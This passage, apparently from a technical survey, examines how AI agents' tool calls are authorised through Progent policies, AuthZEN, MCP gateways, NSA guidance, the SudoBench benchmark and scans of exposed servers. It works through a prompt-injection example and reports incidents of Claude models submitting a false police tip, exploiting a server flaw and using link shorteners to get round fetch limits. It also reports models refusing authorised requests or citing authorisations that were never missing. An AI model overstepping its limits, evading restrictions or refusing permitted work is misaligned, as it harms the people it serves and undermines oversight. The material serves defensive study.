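Few companies could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them. It first receives only the user's request and the list of tools, and under the paper's assumptions the attacker controls neither. For ticket 4821, the first policy could allow the assistant to read that ticket and nothing else. After the assistant has read it, the model can propose an update that also allows a lookup of the author's account, but by then the model has read the fraudster's text.

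Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, an update to a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion when P′ allows even one call that P did not. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, makes the comparison. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but expansions need approval. An injection that fools the drafting model therefore can't add a permission unless the approver accepts it.

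The approver still has to recognise a bad request. If the fraudster's ticket leads the model to propose a lookup of the victim's account, the employee sees an unfamiliar address and must notice that the ticket came from a different one. The company could avoid this approval request by allowing lookups of any customer from the start. An update that limits lookups to the victim's address would then count as a narrowing, and Progent would apply it without asking for approval. The solver guarantees that an update permits no new calls, but not that the correct call is among those permitted.

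Progent also supports fixed rules that take priority over rules the model drafts. Because its conditions compare arguments with fixed values, the company's software would have to copy the ticket author's address from the ticket system into the rule before the assistant starts. The fraudster then could not open the victim's account, whatever they wrote.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the drafting model, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. On ASB, another set of agent security tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by having the system approve every expansion. Automatic approval switches off the protection against expansions, so the results mostly reflect how well the model drafted its policies.

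Without any updates, the first policy reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review would require far fewer decisions than approving every call. The AgentDojo set-up allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for all tasks. A support department that copied it would have to classify `find_account` as sensitive to block the fraudster's lookup.

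*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen those policies. The solver prevents this only if someone rejects the bad expansions. Progent also does not check the agent's text, so the assistant could still send the right customer a false explanation of the charge.

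### Rich Authorization Requests and AuthZEN

A company that buys its assistant, ticket system and policy software from different vendors needs a common way to express permissions at this level. Rich Authorization Requests, which the ID-JAG draft supports, provide one. According to NIST, concern over the static and coarse scopes in traditional tokens prompted the standard. The client describes the access it wants in a field called `authorization_details`, which for the ticket server might contain:

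```
{
  "type": "support_ticket",
  "actions": ["read", "reply"],
  "identifier": "4821"
}
```

If the authorization server grants the request, the ticket server can reject the token for any other ticket. But the client must name the record when it requests the token, and it needs a new token for each ticket. As with Transaction Tokens, the client can't name the customer's account in advance.

AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation project, standardises a permission check at the moment of the call. The tool server, or a gateway in front of it, sends a request to a separate policy service and receives a yes or no. The foundation's members approved the first final version in January 2026, by 81 votes to one with 25 abstentions, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026).

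Each question has four parts, called subject, action, resource and context. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, specify how to derive them from an MCP tool call. In the example in OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, the subject comes from the access token, the action is the tool's name, and the resource is the customer whose identifier appears in the arguments. A similar question about the double charge would be:

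| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | Employee `U0194` |
| Action | `find_account` |
| Resource | Customer `j.lee@mail.example` |
| Context | Agent `support-assistant` |

Olivier argues that this can determine whether a particular agent, acting for a particular user, may call a particular tool with particular arguments, which OAuth scopes can't do. To apply the account rule, the policy service also needs the ticket number, 4821, which is missing from the question in the table. Without it in the context, the service can't check whether j.lee@mail.example wrote the ticket. The application should take the number from the employee's request, since a number chosen by the model could come from injected text.

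AuthZEN can also send people the cases that a rule can't settle, such as a refused lookup for a genuine customer who wrote from a new address. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes letting the policy service mark such a refusal as open to an access request. A supervisor could then verify the customer and approve the lookup. The refusal stands until the policy service evaluates the call again, so the approval doesn't bypass the policy. The employee would see a prompt only for this customer, not for the other forty.

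The MCP profile and the approval profile became official working group drafts in June 2026 (OpenID Foundation, 2026), so their details may still change. *AuthZEN Request/Response Profile for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, an earlier draft (Brossard, Gazitt and Babeanu, 2024), combines the two standards by placing AuthZEN requests and responses in the `authorization_details` field. None of these documents supplies the policy, so the company still has to write it.

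### SudoBench: can the model judge authorisation?

Many agents run without a policy service and leave the model to decide whether an action is allowed. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source systems from the OpenClaw family, which connect agents to chat channels and tools. None gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what that user may do, so the model has to guess whether the user has the authority to give an instruction.

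SudoBench measures how well models decide when they do have this information. It consists of 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm. The scenarios in each pair have the same request, document and tool, but differ in one fact about authority. In one pair, a user asks the agent to complete the action items in a memo, which include emailing a client's contact list to a member of staff. The agent should send the list if a verified colleague wrote the memo, but not if the author is an outsider whose identity the system couldn't verify.

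A third of the pairs vary the author of a document in this way. Another third vary the user's permissions, so the same request is legitimate from one employee but not from another. In the remaining 45 pairs, a verified colleague's document contains a request for an action that the session's permissions may or may not cover. A model passes a pair only if it acts correctly in both halves, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

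Siu and colleagues tested ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in April and May 2026. They gave each model a label with the verified source of every tool result, a list of the session's permissions, both, or neither. The table shows averages over all ten models:

| Information given to the model | Both halves correct | Unauthorised requests not carried out | Authorised requests completed |
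|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.8% | 40% | 61% |
| Source labels | 20.1% | 54% | 63% |
| Permission list | 45.9% | 83% | 61% |
| Both | 49.3% | 86% | 63% |
| Both, with software that blocks every unauthorised call | 62.9% | 100% | 63% |

Without labels or permissions, the models cannot tell the two requests in a pair apart, so the 5.8% is due to chance. By default, they carried out both requests in 55% of pairs, which is a more informative result. With labels and permissions, they refused most unauthorised requests but completed no more of the authorised ones.

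Some models erred mainly towards caution. GPT-5.4 and three others refused 98% to 100% of unauthorised requests when they had both kinds of information, but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests and refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both halves right in 64.4% of pairs.

In an audit of 500 authorised requests that models failed to complete, the model refused 22% by citing the sensitivity of the data, without mentioning the permissions provided. In another 12%, the model claimed that an authorisation was missing when the system had not indicated this. A support assistant that behaves this way might refuse to open a customer's account even though the employee and the policy both allow it.

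The benchmark probably understates how useful the models would be in practice. When models had both kinds of information, 15% of the failures on authorised requests came from a limit of five turns. Excluding those failures, the completion rate would be 66.7%. A model also fails an authorised request if it asks the user for confirmation, though many companies would want an agent to ask before emailing a client list. Under the scoring rules, a memo from a verified colleague is enough authority for the agent to act.

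Siu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model should make authorisation decisions. Three of them also worked on Progent, which does this, but the data support their recommendation in the case of unauthorised calls. The blocking software in the last row is hypothetical and always right. A real system could check permissions against a list, but to handle the outsider's memo it would have to know which text caused the call, which requires tracking data as CaMeL does.

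Telling the model who wrote a document is still worthwhile where no such tracking exists. In the pairs that vary the author, models with source labels refused 91.2% of the outsiders' requests. Attackers can write false labels into a document, and models followed these in 25 of 300 runs, though six of the ten models never did. Models released since then may judge better, but models act on any instruction by default partly because the systems they run in don't show them who wrote it.

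### Unauthorised actions without an attacker

Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is trying to deceive them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an automated test on 18 July 2026 in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, the model filled in the police tip form with a false claim that it had seen someone matching the description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

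Anthropic's written limits for the model banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal details and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of prohibitions allows any action its author forgot to ban. A policy that refuses every action it doesn't explicitly allow would have blocked the tip, unless someone had allowed form submissions. Such a policy is harder to apply in a browser, where an agent may submit a form with the same kind of click it uses to open a link, and Progent doesn't yet cover graphical interfaces.

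The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Claude models had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government agencies' websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

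In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A rule that checks only the text of a tool call's argument can be evaded this way, because a shortened address doesn't show where it leads. The check has to follow the link and apply the rule to its destination.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: excessive initiative, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a model pursuing goals of its own. Only prompt injection requires an attacker. In one example adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. If no account matches the address on ticket 4821, the support assistant might likewise open the account of a customer with a similar name. The account rule would block that lookup too, because it checks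 whose account the assistant is opening, regardless of the reason.

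## 2026: gateways, official guidance and surveys of deployed servers

A company with dozens of tool servers can ask every team to add the account rule to its own server. It can also put a gateway between the agents and the servers to check, filter and log every call in one place.

### One call through a gateway

When the support assistant calls `find_account`, it sends the call to the gateway with a credential. The gateway verifies this credential to identify the employee and the assistant. It then finds the credential that the account server expects, such as an OAuth token or, for an older system, an API key. The assistant never receives this second credential.

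Next, the gateway applies the company's policy, using its own rules or a policy service reached through AuthZEN. It also compares the definition of `find_account` with the copy the company approved. If both checks pass, it forwards the call, returns the result and writes a log entry.

Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe a production gateway in front of dozens of MCP servers. Before the gateway, each team chose its own authentication. Some servers had none because they were "internal only", and others used one key for all callers. To remove a departing employee's access, someone had to contact every team.

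The gateway handles three kinds of call:

| Call | What the client presents | What the gateway attaches |
|---|---|---|
| An employee using their own account | A session handle | The employee's stored token |
| An agent working without a user | A service account's token | A key that the company gave the gateway in advance |
| An employee using a shared service account | A session handle | The service account's credential, after a check that the employee may use it |

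In the first case, the employee signs in through the company's single sign-on. The gateway keeps the resulting token and gives the client an opaque session handle, so the token never reaches the laptop. Anyone who copies the handle may still be able to make calls as the employee, so the handle needs the same protection as a token.

The overnight agent signs in with a service account's name and password. OAuth 2.1 has dropped this method, but the gateway still allows it for machines only. The agent can't obtain an employee's token because that requires a person to sign in.

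Kumar and colleagues consider the third case the easiest to get wrong. If the gateway attached the service account's credential without checking the employee, anyone who could reach the tool would gain all of that account's permissions, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

Even with the check, the account server can identify only the service account, so it can't give a trainee less access than a supervisor if both may use that account. Kumar and colleagues leave decisions about individual records to the systems behind the gateway, which works best when those systems can identify the employee. The company would still have to add the account rule to the gateway's policy and supply the ticket number with each call to stop the fraudster's ticket.

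### Approved copies of tool definitions

Kumar and colleagues don't describe how tool definitions are compared. A gateway can save each tool's name, description and schema, along with a cryptographic hash of them, when a reviewer approves the server. It then computes the hash again whenever the server sends its tool list. Any change produces a different hash, and the gateway can withhold the tool until someone reviews the new text. This stops the rug pulls that researchers demonstrated in 2025.

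The public MCP registry can't supply the approved copy, because it doesn't store tool definitions. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the whole registry in August 2026, which contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier. In a change closer to a rug pull, 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name.

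Most of these changes were probably harmless, since even rewriting a server's description counts as a silent change. But the registry doesn't warn installed clients about them or show companies whether the tools themselves have changed. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company Ox Security found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 indexed servers, some of which used expired domains.

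Pinning covers only what the server declares about a tool. The operator of a remote server can change its code without changing the description, and reviewers often can't inspect that code. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 3,007 of 18,770 servers in the official registry, or 16.0%, had a remote address but offered neither a package nor a link to source code.

### What an intruder gains, and what the gateway misses

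The gateway stores employees' tokens and the keys to service accounts. An intruder who controlled it could call the tool servers behind it as any employee with an active session. Those servers check tokens too, but this gives little protection against such an intruder because the gateway issues the tokens they accept. Kumar and colleagues don't discuss such a break-in, and they report no measurements of security or speed.

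Without a gateway, many of the same keys would be stored on laptops and individual servers, where they are harder to guard and replace. A company can run a separate gateway for its most sensitive systems, so one break-in doesn't expose everything. Each gateway still needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive system it can reach.

A gateway also covers only the calls that clients send through it, which excludes calls between an assistant and a local server on the employee's own machine. If a developer's local server has a key to the account database, the company can block this access only at the database, for example by refusing connections from laptops.

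### The NSA's advice

The NSA (2026) released its guidance on MCP on 20 May, two months before the protocol's July revision. Besides the missing authentication and logs described earlier, the agency found weaknesses in the protocol itself. MCP did not tie a session to an identity, and clients and servers had no way to exchange role-based permissions when they connected. Some implementations could not record a user's approval of an action. The specification set no binding rules for renewing, revoking or reusing tokens, so an attacker with a valid token might replay requests unnoticed.

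The table applies the NSA's main recommendations to the support assistant:

| Recommendation | In the support department |
|---|---|
| Choose maintained servers and audit their code | Review the ticket server before connecting it |
| Separate tools by the sensitivity of their data | Keep the account server apart from tools for public data |
| Validate every parameter | Refuse a lookup with a malformed or oversized address |
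| Run tools in a sandbox with few privileges | Stop the ticket server from reading other files |
| Sign messages and give them an expiry time | Refuse a copied call that someone sends again later |
| Treat every output as untrusted | Check a ticket for injected instructions |
| Filter outgoing connections | Allow the servers to contact only listed addresses |
| Log calls, track vulnerabilities and scan the network | Keep an inventory and look for servers missing from it |

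The NSA gives gateways only qualified support. It says companies can implement most of its advice with standard software, including reverse proxies. But it describes "MCP-aware security proxies", which inspect the calls themselves, as limited and still maturing. It says they may help partially and advises caution in using them with sensitive data.

Some vendors describe the NSA's document differently. McClellan, in *What is the NSA MCP security baseline?*, published by the software company Speakeasy, lists four "operational requirements", including trust chains between "clients, gateways, and servers". That phrase isn't in the NSA's document, which makes recommendations, not requirements. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* is closer to the original when it calls the work an inventory, access-control and monitoring project.

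PolicyLayer, which sells policy enforcement for tool calls, agrees that maturity is a concern for products that use one model to evaluate another's calls. It argues that fixed rules are different because the same input always produces the same decision. Fixed rules are easier to audit, but the NSA based its caution on how new these proxies are and made no exception for fixed-rule proxies.

For agent security in general, the NSA refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from April 2026 that it credits to the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre. The Center for Internet Security, which publishes security benchmarks, released an MCP companion guide the same month (CIS, 2026). OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of web security risks, maintains an MCP Top 10.

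### How many servers have no authentication

The best available figure is 40.55%, from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and found 28,715 possible servers. They sent each an MCP opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. In a random sample of 100 of these, one was not an MCP server.

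Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data. One, which a company had meant for internal use, gave access to over 5,000 records from the company's customer database, including names, phone numbers and home addresses. The 40.55% is therefore not the share of servers leaking company data. It also excludes servers inside company networks, which the search engines can't reach.

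Other counts give very different results. Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live servers for OAuth. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* examined exposed servers in companies' cloud environments. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) used a much smaller sample from June 2025. The often-quoted figure of 1,862 exposed servers comes from Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*.

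| Source | Servers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% had no authentication |
| Padilla | 414 live servers, July 2026 | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| Wiz | Exposed servers in cloud environments | About 70% listed their tools to anonymous callers, and about 42% returned data |
| Kraishan | Source code of 14,353 registered servers | 9.57% appeared to accept network calls without authentication |
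| *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* | 76 reachable servers | 13, or 17%, did not enforce authentication |
| Goldberg | 119 of 1,862 exposed servers, checked by hand | All 119 listed their tools without authentication |

Padilla's 91.8% includes servers protected by an API key. The comparable share in Zhou and colleagues' data is 69.55% (40.55% + 29.00%). Kraishan's figure is low partly because the registry includes local servers, which don't accept network calls. Wiz points out that a server can safely list its tools to anyone if it refuses anonymous calls to them.

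Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started scanning for them only on 24 April, so the increase could reflect either new servers or better detection of existing ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each implementation, 325 in total. 96.6% of the servers had flaws in dynamic client registration, the method that MCP deprecated in July. The sample probably under-represents well-run company servers, because the researchers could test only servers that let unknown clients register automatically, and they excluded 316 with strict enterprise access controls.

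### Flaws in the tools themselves

Authentication doesn't stop an authorised caller from misusing a tool. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the source code of 10,121 public servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. They didn't contact any live deployments.

The scanner SCAN-MCP uses a language model to match each tool to the code that runs it. Program analysis then extracts that code, and the model proposes ways for untrusted input to reach a dangerous operation. Fixed checks discard implausible proposals. Unlike most scanners, it also looks for harm that requires several tools in sequence.

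It produced 27,123 reports, 31% of which involved such a sequence. The researchers tried to reproduce all 150 reports for a sample of 100 servers and succeeded with 124 (82.67%). The full total is therefore not a count of confirmed vulnerabilities, and some reports may describe the same flaw.

The researchers confirmed 19 problems that involved several tools, across nine servers in the sample. One server blocked dangerous commands by checking their text, but it also had a tool for writing files, so an attacker could put a forbidden command in a file and then run the file. The last tool did not produce the harmful effect alone in any of the 19 cases. A gateway that judges each call separately could approve every step of such an attack.

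Other scanners did worse on the same sample. The researchers confirmed 19% of reports from Semgrep, a general code scanner, and 37% of those from Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Schipper (2026) points to a similar problem reported in a July study, *Rethinking MCP Security*, by Chen, An and colleagues (2026). The study found that existing scanners' risk signals were unreliable. The scanners labelled 96.89% of servers as risky, so the label can't help a company choose between them.

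Tracking published vulnerabilities, as the NSA advises, also requires filtering out irrelevant records. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 records from the public CVE list and validated only 24 as MCP vulnerabilities, partly because the abbreviation has other meanings. Most of the 24 were rated high or critical.

### What practitioners report

Internet scans can't show how companies control access internally. *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews of 90 to 120 minutes with each of 20 practitioners at eight internet and financial companies. Only 30% of teams had fine-grained permissions for individual interfaces. Most of the rest distinguished only between administrators and ordinary users, so an assistant acting for an ordinary user would get everything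 that role allows.

Only 20% of participants, or four people, reported active defences such as prompt injection detection. The sample was small and the researchers chose participants for their experience with MCP, so the figures can't be generalised to all companies. Some figures are hard to interpret even within the study. The study reports that 80% of the 11 participants from internet companies worried about prompt injection, but 80% of 11 is not a whole number.

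All participants said the main obstacle to repairing a fault was locating its cause. A team that can't trace an ordinary failure through its tools will probably struggle to trace an attack.

### Finding agents that nobody approved

The NSA recommends scanning company networks for unauthorised servers. Such a scan can find a server that listens on the network, but it misses a local server that communicates over standard input and output, because that server opens no port. The company has to look for local servers on the laptops that run them.

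Canale and Soulis built a Windows program for this called Agent Detector, which runs every hour. It looks for connections to known AI services, MCP configuration files, installed tools and traces of past programs. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything. Employees may otherwise have little reason to mention their tools. In a 2025 survey that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% avoided revealing when they had used AI.

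Behaviour alone is poor evidence that a program is an agent, because ordinary software that installs packages also contacts remote services and runs commands. Canale and Soulis tested this with "behavioural twins", programs that acted like agents but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin, while Agent Detector flagged none.

The test covered 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, with five runs of each on one workstation. Agent Detector found every agent in most runs, but an agent that connected only intermittently appeared in about one scan in three. If hourly scans were independent, the chance of detecting it during an eight-hour day would be

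1 − (2/3)⁸ ≈ 96%

An agent on a fixed schedule could run between scans every time. Agent Detector also misses very short-lived agents, agents inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux, and MCP servers declared only in a project's own folder. Real agents on varied laptops may be harder to find than the artificial ones.

### What an audit log must record

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. To connect the call with the person who authorised it, the log also needs the original request and the decision that allowed it. For the double charge, an entry could contain:

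| Field | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Request | `req-5512`, "Handle ticket 4821" | Which instruction started the work |
| Employee | `U0194` | Who gave the instruction |
| Agent | `support-assistant`, copy 3 | Which program made the call |
| Credential | `accounts-service` | Which account the gateway used |
| Call | `find_account`, `j.lee@mail.example` | What the agent asked for |
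| Tool definition | Hash of the approved version | Which description the company had approved |
| Decision | Allowed by the account rule, version 12 | Why the gateway let the call through |
| Approval | None required | Whether a person approved this call |
| Result | Time and hash of the returned record | When the call ran and what came back |

Several people may each have authorised part of an action. The employee asked for the work, an administrator wrote the rule, and a supervisor may have approved an exception. If the log names only the employee, investigators could blame that person for the administrator's mistake. If someone approved the call, the log should also record what the approval prompt showed them.

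Every later call has to include the request's identifier, or the gateway's log entries can't be matched with those of the systems behind it. This matters most when the gateway uses a shared service account. According to PolicyLayer, recent MCP revisions have formalised Trace Context, a web standard for passing such identifiers between services.

An attack on a server without authentication can go unnoticed. Wiz explains that such a server uses the same stored credential for every caller. A stranger's call therefore reaches the database as a normal, authorised request, with no failed sign-in to trigger an alert.

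If the fraudster's ticket succeeds, an investigator can compare who wrote ticket 4821 with who owns the account the assistant opened under the same request. The gateway could make the same comparison automatically and raise an alert before the assistant replies. But if the assistant read the ticket through a local server, the gateway's log will contain only the account lookup.
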